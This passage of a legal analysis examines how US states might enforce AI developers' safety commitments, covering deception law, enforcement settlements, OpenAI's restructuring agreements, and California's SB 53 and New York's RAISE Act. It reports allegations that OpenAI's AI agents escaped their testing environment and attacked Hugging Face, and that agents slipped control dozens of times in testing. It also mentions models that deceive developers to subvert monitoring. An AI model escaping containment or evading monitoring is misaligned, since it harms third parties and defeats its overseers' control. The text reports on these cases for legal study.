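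A public authority tried to rely on a company's assurances in *Charter Township of Ypsilanti v. General Motors* (1993) and failed. The township had given General Motors tax relief on a plant, and the company had said that its investment there would help maintain employment if demand was favourable. When General Motors decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to keep the work in Ypsilanti. Michigan's court of appeals reversed the order because it read the company's statements as the usual optimism of a business seeking tax relief, not as a promise. The accord's phrase "committed to" is firmer than General Motors' hope about demand. But Ypsilanti had given up tax revenue, and a state suing on the accord might not be able to show a similar loss.

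A state would similarly need to have given something up in reliance on the promise. Suppose a state education department was about to pay an outside laboratory to test a chatbot for its schools. It cancelled the tests after the developer promised to have its controls independently audited, then learned that the developer had never hired an auditor. An email explaining the cancellation would be good evidence of reliance. The company would argue that it was unreasonable to rely on a promise that the president had publicly called only morally binding, or to assume that a general audit would cover use in schools. Even if the state won, the court might award only the cost of arranging the tests later.

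A state could instead argue that its legislature dropped an AI bill because the companies had promised to regulate themselves, but lawmakers rarely abandon a bill for a single reason and can usually introduce it again. There is also little sign that the accord has made states hold back. Duball reports that state legislatures are still passing rules on chatbots and automated decisions while Congress remains deadlocked.

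## How a broken safety commitment can become a deception claim

A state can sue for deception over a commitment it never signed. It makes little difference that the White House accord names no enforcer, because the state is suing over what the company led consumers to believe. But companies often break promises they meant to keep, which is not the same as misleading people. The state therefore has to find a false or misleading statement, either in the promise itself or in what the company later said about it.

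### When a promise is a false statement

If a developer says "an outside firm audits our safety controls" and no firm does, the statement is false, and under most consumer-protection statutes the company's state of mind hardly matters. A promise such as "we will hire an outside firm to audit our safety controls" is harder to call false. A company that never hires anyone has broken its word, but it may have described its plans accurately when it made the promise.

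A company that makes a promise conveys at least one present fact, that it intends to keep the promise. In the English case *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice* (1885), a company's directors borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to improve the buildings and expand the business, when they really needed it to pay debts. The court held them liable for deceit, and one judge remarked that a person's state of mind is as much a fact as the state of their digestion. American courts apply the same rule, which they call promissory fraud.

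Breaking the promise does not prove that the company never meant to keep it. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), a director said that his company had promised him a fee for finding a buyer for its property and then refused to pay. California's supreme court let him pursue a fraud claim, but warned that he would need more evidence of intent than the refusal. Against an AI developer, that evidence might be a budget approved in the month of the signing with no money for an auditor.

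A company may also be liable under consumer-protection law if it made a promise sincerely but had no plan for keeping it. People who hear that a company will have its controls audited by a certain date are likely to assume that it has worked out how. If it has not, the promise could mislead them even though the executives hoped to keep it. The FTC already treats an objective claim about a product as implying that the company has a reasonable basis for it, and a state would argue that a dated promise implies the same. Courts have said less about promises than about product claims, so this theory is riskier.

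A pledge can also become misleading after the company has made it. Suppose a developer sincerely promises an audit, drops the idea six months later and leaves the promise on its website. Anyone who reads the page after that is misled about what the company intends. The state would need only a record of the decision and an archived copy of the page, and would not have to prove what executives were thinking when they made the promise.

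Some statutes, including Arizona's and Virginia's, make it easier to argue that a broken safety commitment is deceptive because they list a "false promise" among the practices they prohibit. A company sued under these statutes cannot answer that a promise is not a statement of fact, but it can still argue that the promise was true when made.

### Privacy promises and industry codes

Most of the precedents come from the FTC, which has been suing companies since the late 1990s over privacy promises they often had no legal duty to make. Toysmart, an online toy shop, told customers it would never share their information with a third party. When the business failed in 2000, it offered its customer list for sale. The FTC alleged that the promise was deceptive because Toysmart had broken it, and did not allege that the company had planned a sale when it made the promise.

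The theory in Toysmart goes further than promissory fraud, and a state could cite it to argue that a broken promise is enough for a deception claim. But Toysmart settled, so no court fully tested the theory. Toysmart's customers had also handed over their details under the policy that contained the promise, while few people have given an AI developer anything because of the White House accord.

The FTC's 2012 case against Google is closer to one about a safety commitment because it involved an industry code. Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that its default settings would keep Google's advertising cookies from tracking them, then got around those settings for many users. The FTC alleged that Google had misled Safari users about the cookies and had falsely claimed to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group whose members promise to disclose how they collect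 data. No law required Google to adopt the code, but once Google said it complied, the FTC could treat that statement as a misrepresentation.

Google paid a $22.5 million penalty. The FTC could seek it because a 2011 FTC order from an earlier privacy case already prohibited Google from misrepresenting its compliance with privacy programmes. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under its general statute, but many attorneys general can.

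A company can face a deception claim over a code even if it followed the code's substance. In 2014 the FTC settled with twelve companies, including the file-sharing firm BitTorrent and the Atlanta Falcons football team, that claimed to hold current certification under a data-protection arrangement between the United States and Europe but had let it lapse. The FTC did not need to show that they had mishandled anyone's data, because their claim to be certified was false. An AI developer that writes "we comply with the White House accord" on its website after missing the December deadline for hiring an auditor would be in much the same position.

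### Vague wording and later amendments

Companies often respond to such claims by arguing that their promises were too general to be false. The hotel group Wyndham told guests that it protected their information with "industry standard practices". Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC sued for deception and unfairness. In 2014, a federal judge in New Jersey refused Wyndham's request to dismiss the deception claim. The accord's promise of "robust internal controls" is harder to test, because hotels could look to established security standards for payment cards, while AI developers are still writing their own standards.

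Safety frameworks are more detailed, but people still disagree about what they require. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous".

Ambiguity hurts a state less in a deception claim than in a contract claim, because a statement can be deceptive if even one of its reasonable meanings is false. The state could therefore accept that OpenAI's reading was reasonable and argue that the Midas Project's was reasonable too. That argument is harder to make because framework documents are mostly for specialists. A court would probably ask how a specialist would read them, and OpenAI would call witnesses who agree with its reading.

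Developers can also amend their frameworks, and the Seoul commitments expressly allow this if the company is open about the change. But an amendment does not necessarily undo what the developer told earlier customers. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. It rented the information anyway, then rewrote its policy to permit this and applied the new policy to people who had signed up under the old one. In 2004 the FTC alleged that the retroactive change was unfair and that the original promise had been deceptive.

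The analogy is strongest when a customer has already paid. Suppose a developer tells hospitals that it will not release a model above a certain risk threshold without extra safeguards, sells them annual subscriptions, and raises the threshold in the third month. The new wording accurately informs hospitals that buy later, but the earlier buyers chose the service under the old promise and may not have seen an announcement on a research blog.

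### Nike's letters and pledges that consumers never see

The state's biggest problem is often showing that consumers saw the pledge at all. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) helps a little, because it concerned statements a company made mostly outside its advertisements. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of tolerating poor conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike answered in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that workers earned on average double the local minimum wage and received free meals and health care. Marc Kasky, a California resident, alleged that such statements were false and sued under the state's consumer-protection laws, which then allowed anyone to sue on the public's behalf.

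California's supreme court had to decide whether Nike's statements were commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly than political debate. The court held, by four votes to three, that they were, because Nike sold shoes, was addressing potential buyers, and was making factual claims about its own operations. It did not decide whether the claims were true.

An attorney general could use that reasoning against a developer that describes its safety practices in open letters or interviews. But Nike's claims were about present conditions, and some of its letters went to universities that bought its products. Signing a document with the president is further from a sale than writing to those customers. A state could answer that the accord's stated aim is to build trust with customers, so customers are part of its intended audience.

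Texas takes a much broader view. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, write that the attorney general reads the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act as covering deceptive statements whether or not they reached consumers or anyone relied on them. On that reading, Texas could search a company's public statements, including "old, obscure or subjective statements", for anything that differs from what the company does. They cite the state's suit against the gaming platform Roblox as an example.

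That is an enforcer's interpretation, and a court may not accept it. Courts usually ask whether a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and that test is hard to apply to a document that almost no consumer knew about.

### Recycling targets and a net-zero pledge

Environmental cases offer the closest comparison for promises about the distant future. Coca-Cola said it would make all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and use at least 50% recycled material in it by 2030. It also made more general statements about a sustainable future. Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued in the District of Columbia, alleging that the company remained a leading plastic polluter, had missed earlier recycling targets and misled consumers about its efforts. A trial judge dismissed the case because the statements were aspirational and did not concern a particular product.

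In *Earth Island Institute v. Coca-Cola* (2024), the District of Columbia's highest court reinstated Earth Island's lawsuit. The judges held that an aspirational statement can still mislead if it leads consumers to believe that the company is making serious efforts when it isn't. They also allowed the group to rely on the overall impression left by several statements. For an AI developer, a vague statement about caring for safety may therefore mean more to readers when it appears beside a promise to complete an audit by a set date. The ruling let Earth Island try to prove its case but did not establish that Coca-Cola had deceived anyone, and state courts do not have to follow it.

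New York's suit against the meat company JBS is the most useful precedent for an attorney general. JBS had pledged to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2040, and in 2021 it told readers in a full-page newspaper advertisement that bacon, chicken wings and steak with net-zero emissions were possible. Letitia James, the state's attorney general, sued the company's American subsidiary in February 2024. She alleged that JBS had no viable plan to meet the target, had not calculated its total emissions when it made the pledge, and intended to produce more meat.

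James could sue before JBS's 2040 target date because her theory was that the pledge misled consumers about the state of the company's planning when it advertised. The trial judge dismissed the complaint in January 2025 but allowed the state to amend it. The two sides settled that November. JBS paid $1.1 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to describe net zero as a goal or ambition, not a pledge or commitment.

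| Case | Who sued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Toysmart (2000) | FTC | settlement; the customer list was later destroyed |
| Gateway Learning (2004) | FTC | settlement; the company gave up $4,608 in rental income |
| Google (2012) | US Justice Department, for the FTC | settlement approved by a judge; Google denied liability |
| Wyndham (2012) | FTC | ruling that the deception claim could proceed, then settlement |
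| *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) | a California resident | ruling that the statements were commercial speech, then a $1.5 million settlement in 2003 |
| *Earth Island v. Coca-Cola* (2024) | a non-profit group | ruling that the claim could proceed |
| JBS (2024) | New York's attorney general | dismissal with permission to amend, then settlement |

An attorney general brought only one of the seven cases, the JBS case, and none has produced a judgment after trial on whether the company misled consumers. The cases are better evidence that a state can get a settlement than that it would win. They also give developers a reason to make weaker commitments. The accord's signatories have already used weaker wording for the board committee, which they only "aim" to convene by January 2027. Under the Coca-Cola ruling, however, calling something an aim does not always protect a company.

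### What the compliance study measured

Before pleading a broken commitment, a state needs to know whether the company broke it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines this question for the eight promises of 2023. It scores all sixteen companies that had accepted them by July 2024, when Apple joined. The paper uses thirty indicators drawn from the wording of the commitments, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers or had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company received one point for each indicator if the researchers found enough public documentation from the company, and zero otherwise.

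The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places and each scored at least 60%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. The eleven included Meta and Nvidia, which later signed the 2026 accord.

A score of zero does not show that a company left its weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish information about what they did, and describing security measures in detail may help thieves. Some of the sixteen companies also do little model development, so the promise to protect unreleased weights may have required little of them. The researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, and they accept that a company may have kept a promise without publishing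 proof.

A high score does not prove compliance either. The study relied on what companies published about themselves and excluded leaks and press reports, so it would not have counted former employees' accounts that OpenAI had neglected safety work. OpenAI could come first even if those accounts were true.

A low score gives an attorney general reason to investigate. An investigative demand could require a company to produce its security policies and records showing whether staff followed them, which would settle many points that the researchers could not. Some indicators would be hard to judge even with every document available. One is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, since a team can have a large budget and still be overruled on launch dates.

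Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and a public report after six months on what each company has done. Such reports would also help states bring deception claims. A company that publishes nothing has made no statement about its compliance, while a false report would contain statements about the present that a state could check.

### A signatory that never appoints an auditor

Suppose one of the six companies has still not appointed an outside assessor by 29 September 2027, a year after signing the accord. The December statement set a deadline of 31 December 2026, so the company is nearly nine months late. It has never mentioned the audit to its customers. An attorney general sues it for deception.

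The state must first connect the promise to trade or commerce. The company will say that it signed a policy document at the White House and was not selling anything. The state can cite *Kasky* in reply, because the company was describing how it runs its business and hoped to reassure customers. A judge could accept either argument.

The representation is clearer because the company promised to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess its controls, which implies that it intended to appoint one. The deadline needs more proof because it comes from a statement the White House posted. The state would have to show that the company agreed to the date or allowed the White House to announce it on the company's behalf.

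The state must then prove that the promise was misleading. A year without an auditor is some evidence of this, but not enough on its own. If the company's emails show that it approached three firms in November 2026 and negotiated with each, but that talks failed over how much access the auditors would have to unreleased models, the claim would probably fail. The company handled the matter badly, but it meant what it said and had begun to act on it. If the emails instead show that executives agreed before the signing to put off the audit indefinitely, the state can show that the company misrepresented its intentions.

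Even with those emails, the state has to show that reasonable consumers were likely to be misled. It could cite news coverage of the signing and a survey of what people thought the promise meant. The company would reply that most of its users had never heard of the accord, and that those who had also heard the president call it morally binding. Texas's reading of its statute would avoid much of this problem if a court accepted that reading.

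The company can dispute materiality for similar reasons. Even if the court presumes that safety claims are material, as the FTC does, the company can offer evidence that nobody chose a chatbot because of the accord. The state could use its survey to ask whether customers would pay more for an audited product.

The state would probably lose without the damaging emails. The emails would make the case worth bringing, but the state would still run a real risk of losing on the question of audience.

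The case would be different if, in March 2027, the company still had no auditor but added this line to the page where it sells subscriptions: "Independent experts audit our safety controls." The page is part of a sale, so the link to commerce is no longer in doubt, and its readers are the customers the statute protects. The statement is also about the present, so the three failed negotiations no longer help the company. Sincere efforts to find an auditor do not make it true that one is at work.

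Materiality also becomes easier to prove, because the claim is express and concerns safety, and the company evidently thought it might help sell subscriptions. The remaining dispute would be over what the words mean. The company might say that "independent experts" meant university researchers who had tested its models, and the state would answer that customers who read "audit" expect someone to check the company's controls as well as its products.

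The company might have used more careful wording, such as "We have committed to independent audits." That would be literally true, because the company signed the accord. But a customer would probably think that audits had begun or were about to begin, and by March the company knew that neither was true. A state could sue over that impression, although it might need a survey to prove that customers had it.

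The state could bring the same claim over the advertisement even if the developer had never signed the accord. The accord would still be useful evidence, because a company that had promised to hire an auditor and missed the deadline could not easily say it thought it had one.

### What the filed complaints say about commitments

Florida's complaint against OpenAI uses safety commitments in this supporting role. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Sam Altman pledged 20% of the company's computing power to a "superalignment" team, which would work on the danger of an AI that seems helpful and then betrays humanity. According to Florida, the team received only 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest and worst chips, and OpenAI later dissolved it.

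A percentage is much easier to check than a promise to take safety seriously, but the exact wording matters. Florida dates the pledge to 2022 and describes it as a share of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI's public announcement, in July 2023, offered 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, so OpenAI could argue that a low figure in the first year broke no promise. Florida could reasonably reply that OpenAI apparently stopped trying when it closed the team after less than a year. Florida would still need evidence that OpenAI never intended to deliver the 20%, or that the announcement misled people who were choosing a chatbot.

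Florida also refers to OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The state says that the framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by highly qualified specialists and outside auditors, and that employees were dismayed when the company treated it as an afterthought during the hurried testing of GPT-4o. Florida does not allege that any consumer read the framework.

Florida incorporates both allegations into its deception count as factual background, but its list of deceptive statements in that count includes neither the 20% pledge nor the framework. The closest item is the allegation that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The pledge and the framework may be most useful as evidence of what OpenAI knew and what it considered adequate. OpenAI would find it awkward to call a week of testing adequate if its own framework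 required more.

The complaint does not mention the White House commitments of 2023 or the Seoul commitments, although OpenAI accepted both. A footnote cites an article whose headline accuses the company of breaking a promise to test its AI rigorously, but Florida does not identify the promise or base a claim on it. Florida filed almost four months before the White House accord was signed, so the complaint could not have mentioned it.

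The eight states that sued on 14 October could have cited the accord, but the claims described in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) concern ChatGPT's design and marketing, not any signed pledge.

Texas sued nine days later. The claims Bot Mutiny describes from the state's petition also concern ChatGPT's safety, reliability and humanlike manner. Texas wants new models to need an outside evaluator's approval. That evaluator would resemble the assessor OpenAI promised in September, but the accord gave the assessor no power to stop a release.

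California's November suit comes closest to alleging deception about safety practices themselves. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the state, OpenAI missed signs that its AI agents had escaped from their testing environment before they attacked Hugging Face in July, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI also allegedly admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

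OpenAI's public assurances described its existing practice, so California does not have to prove that OpenAI secretly planned to break a promise. California also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Consumers cannot have been misled by a policy they never saw, but a breach of it could show that the public assurances were untrue. OpenAI could answer that it did monitor its models and that monitoring sometimes fails. The dispute would then shift towards how much control its public statements implied.

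The California Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If a court orders fuller disclosure, the monitoring logs from the weeks before the attack would be the natural records to examine first, since they should show whether anyone was watching during that period.

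## Commitments a state can enforce directly

A state has an easier case when a developer made its promise to the attorney general, or when a statute requires the developer to keep its published promises. The state then has to prove that the developer broke the promise, but not that any consumer read it. Neither is true of the White House accord, but Texas has a settlement with Pieces, and California and Delaware have agreements with OpenAI about its restructuring. California also penalises the largest developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027.

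### When a company breaks a settlement

An assurance of voluntary compliance and a consent judgment differ most when the company breaks them. If the company breaks a consent judgment, the attorney general can ask the court that entered it to hold the company in contempt. The state has to show what the order required and that the company did not comply, but it does not have to prove the original deception. The judge can then fine the company, for example for each day until it complies.

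The order has to be clear, though. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), a judge ordered a dockworkers' union to comply with an arbitrator's award and later held it in contempt. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding because the order did not specify what the union had to do. A developer that agreed in a consent judgment to maintain "robust internal controls", the accord's phrase, could raise a similar defence. That defence would be much weaker if the developer had agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 March and had not done so.

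A company cannot loosen a consent judgment without a judge's approval. Since *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), federal courts have generally required a significant change in the facts or the law before granting approval. State courts apply their own rules.

An assurance of voluntary compliance is usually quicker to agree on, and its legal force depends on the state's statute. In Texas, the attorney general files the assurance with a district court for approval. If the company later breaks it, the state still has to bring a new claim. But under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove the state's case unless the company produces evidence to the contrary. Pennsylvania's statute is stricter, because a company that breaks an assurance filed in court owes a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation.

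### What Pieces promised Texas

In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces through an assurance of voluntary compliance about a single advertised figure. Pieces claimed that its product had a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. A hallucination is a false or misleading output from a generative AI system. The figure depended on which errors were classified as severe, though it sounds like a general error rate. An incorrect date in a patient's history might not count, but a doctor would still want to know how often such mistakes happened.

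Pieces agreed either to explain clearly what its figures mean or to have an auditor substantiate them. Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG* adds that the company must disclose how it calculates its figures and any known risk of error. The agreement runs for five years. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces paid no money, denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate.

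The Texas attorney general and Pieces disagreed about what their agreement covered. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* describes the allegations as covering both accuracy and safety. In a statement quoted by Alder in *The HIPAA Journal*, Pieces said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. According to the company, the agreement did not mention safety and dealt only with how Pieces reported hallucination rates. Pieces also pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying such errors.

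Texas has not publicly accused Pieces of breaking the agreement. If it does, the agreement's wording will matter more than the press release. Suppose Pieces advertised a new accuracy figure next year without explaining it or having it audited. Texas could prove the breach from the advertisement and the missing audit report, and Pieces would then have to show that hospitals were not likely to be misled. If an error in a summary injured a patient but Pieces had described its error rate honestly, the injury would not by itself show a breach. Pieces promised to describe its product's performance accurately, which is a narrower commitment than promising to make the product safer.

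### The tobacco settlement

States have enforced a much larger settlement for decades. In the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, the four largest US cigarette companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to make annual payments with no end date and to limit their marketing. Each state had its own court enter the terms, so one state could act on a breach without waiting for the others. The companies also paid $50 million into a fund for enforcement.

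California went to court in 2001 to enforce its order against R.J. Reynolds. The company had promised not to take any action, "directly or indirectly, to target Youth" in its advertising, but it continued to buy space in magazines with many teenage readers, saying it was aiming at adults. In 2004 a state appeals court upheld the finding that Reynolds had broken its promise but sent the $20 million penalty back to the trial judge. The company settled for $17.25 million.

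The promise about young people was as open to interpretation as many AI safety commitments, but it was enforceable in practice because readership surveys could show how many teenagers saw the advertisements. A settlement with an AI developer would need a comparable source of evidence, such as regular tests of the chatbot by someone the developer does not control.

### OpenAI's restructuring and the power over charities

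California and Delaware obtained safety promises from OpenAI without accusing it of deceiving anyone. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and an attorney general can go to court if it does not. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charities that hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere.

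That gave both offices a way to oppose OpenAI's first restructuring plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the finances. After pressure from Jennings and California's Rob Bonta, OpenAI proposed instead to keep the nonprofit in control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter.

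Bonta and Jennings also used the review to raise the deaths of young people who had used chatbots. In a September 2025 letter quoted by MLex (2025), they told OpenAI's board that ensuring AI's safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. On that theory, an unsafe product could breach the charity's purpose even if OpenAI had never called it safe. But the theory would be difficult to apply to a particular product, because courts generally give a charity's directors wide discretion over how they pursue its mission.

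### The safety terms

In late October 2025, Jennings issued a statement that she did not object to the new structure, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Each document depends on OpenAI's promises about how it will make safety decisions.

When the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company decide a safety or security matter, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the model's risk is below OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, and has the right to attend the company's board meetings and receive the same information as its directors.

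The memorandum (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) also requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters, and to send the contract promptly to the attorney general. OpenAI further agreed to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which is the commitment in the memorandum closest to the claims in the consumer-protection suits.

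These terms mostly control who decides and what they may consider. If OpenAI abolished the committee, or put the company's chief executive in charge of it, California could easily prove a breach. A breach would be much harder to prove if the committee approved a model that later turned out to be dangerous, because the committee can stop a release but has no duty to stop any particular one. The ban on considering shareholders' interests is a real duty, but a violation would be hard to prove because directors seldom record in the minutes that they approved a release for financial reasons.

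Critics doubted that the structure would change much. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The agreements partly address his objection by requiring that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. The remaining directors could still serve on both.

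### Enforcing the OpenAI agreements

California's memorandum avoids most of the problems that would defeat a contract claim based on the White House accord. The attorney general is a party to it, and he agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for OpenAI's promises. OpenAI also agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would resolve any dispute, which is strong evidence that it expected the terms to be legally binding. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

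However, it specifies no penalty. California would probably ask the judge to order OpenAI to keep its promises, for instance by restoring a power it had taken from the committee. The state could also argue that its decision not to object no longer holds, because Bonta relied on OpenAI's information and representations when he made it. Reversing the restructuring after investors had bought shares would be extremely disruptive, so that argument is likely to be more useful in negotiations than in court.

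The memorandum also helps California learn about problems early. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in control of the company, a change to the mission or a reduction in its own power to appoint directors. It must give the same notice before either headquarters moves out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. But the notice gives him no veto, so he would have 21 days to persuade OpenAI to reconsider or to prepare a case. Senior staff must also be available to meet his office every quarter.

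Delaware's position is less clear. Jennings secured the main safety terms and advance notice of significant governance changes as conditions of her statement. If OpenAI broke a condition, she would probably rely on her existing power to sue on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries. Other attorneys general cannot enforce either document. Florida, for example, did not sign the agreement and gave OpenAI nothing in return for the promise about teenagers, though it could use that promise as evidence of what OpenAI knew.

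Neither state is known to have gone to court over a breach. California could have tried to enforce the memorandum in its November 2026 suit against OpenAI, which it filed in the San Francisco Superior Court, the court that would also hear a dispute about the memorandum. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called. But the claims described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) are for deception and public nuisance. The state wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports since the attack.

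The memorandum might still become relevant because OpenAI agreed in it to provide "timely information about its operations" before its regular meetings with the attorney general, whose office now accuses the company of withholding details of security incidents. But a judge might decide that this clause covers only preparation for the meetings. The memorandum does not affect either side's rights in other litigation, so OpenAI cannot use it as a defence to the consumer-protection claims.

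### How SB 53 makes a published framework binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers whether or not they have signed voluntary commitments. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later modifications. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

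A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. When it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risks from models it uses internally.

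The requirement that developers "comply with" their own frameworks helps a state most. If a developer's framework says an independent auditor will check its safety controls every year, and the developer never hires one, the attorney general could prove a violation from those two facts alone. OpenAI, Google and the other signatories could therefore make the accord's promise of an outside assessor enforceable in California by copying it into their frameworks, though the risk of a lawsuit gives them a reason not to.

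SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm falls outside that definition, so the statute would add little to the cases about children.

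### False statements without a consumer

SB 53 also has its own ban on deception. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework.

The ban does not mention consumers, sales or advertising, so a false statement to a legislative committee or in a technical report could break it, even if the statement might be difficult to challenge under a consumer-protection statute. Unlike most consumer-protection statutes, the ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that an audit had taken place, but had not checked, might meet the first requirement but not the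 second.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies the penalty only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break SB 53 without owing a penalty under it. Because SB 53 preserves existing remedies, the attorney general might instead sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break another law.

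SB 53 may also help the attorney general learn of violations. It bars a developer from punishing employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the statute and tell the attorney general. An employee who knows that the company skipped a promised test could therefore give the state a reason to investigate before anyone outside the company notices.

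### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles SB 53. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, still differs somewhat from California's.

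| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | since 1 January 2026 | from 1 January 2027 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | more than 10²⁶ operations in training and revenue above $500 million | the same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Content of the framework | how the company "approaches" ten subjects | "in detail", how the company "handles" the same subjects |
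| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | the attorney general | the attorney general |

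Both states require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also requires large developers to file a statement disclosing their ownership and contacts, and to help pay for the new office. The office can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that fails to file, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, so the attorney general will not have to sue over every missing form.

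Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer that operates nationally may therefore have to defend the same framework in several states, unless federal law displaces the state laws.

### SB 53's first year

As of early December 2026, California is not known to have sued anyone under SB 53. The first public accusation was the Midas Project's complaint in February about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

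The ambiguity that OpenAI acknowledged in its framework could help the state in a deception case, but under SB 53 it would probably help OpenAI. The state would be seeking a penalty for breaking a rule, and judges are often reluctant to penalise a company that followed a reasonable reading of an unclear rule. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if it had applied the same reading to earlier models than if it had adopted that reading only after the Midas Project complained.

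The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may not have been a "critical safety incident" that OpenAI had to report under the statute. Most categories of incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack is not known to have caused any of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception. The model's escape from its test environment was not necessarily deception, so the state would need to know how the model got out and whether it hid what it was doing.

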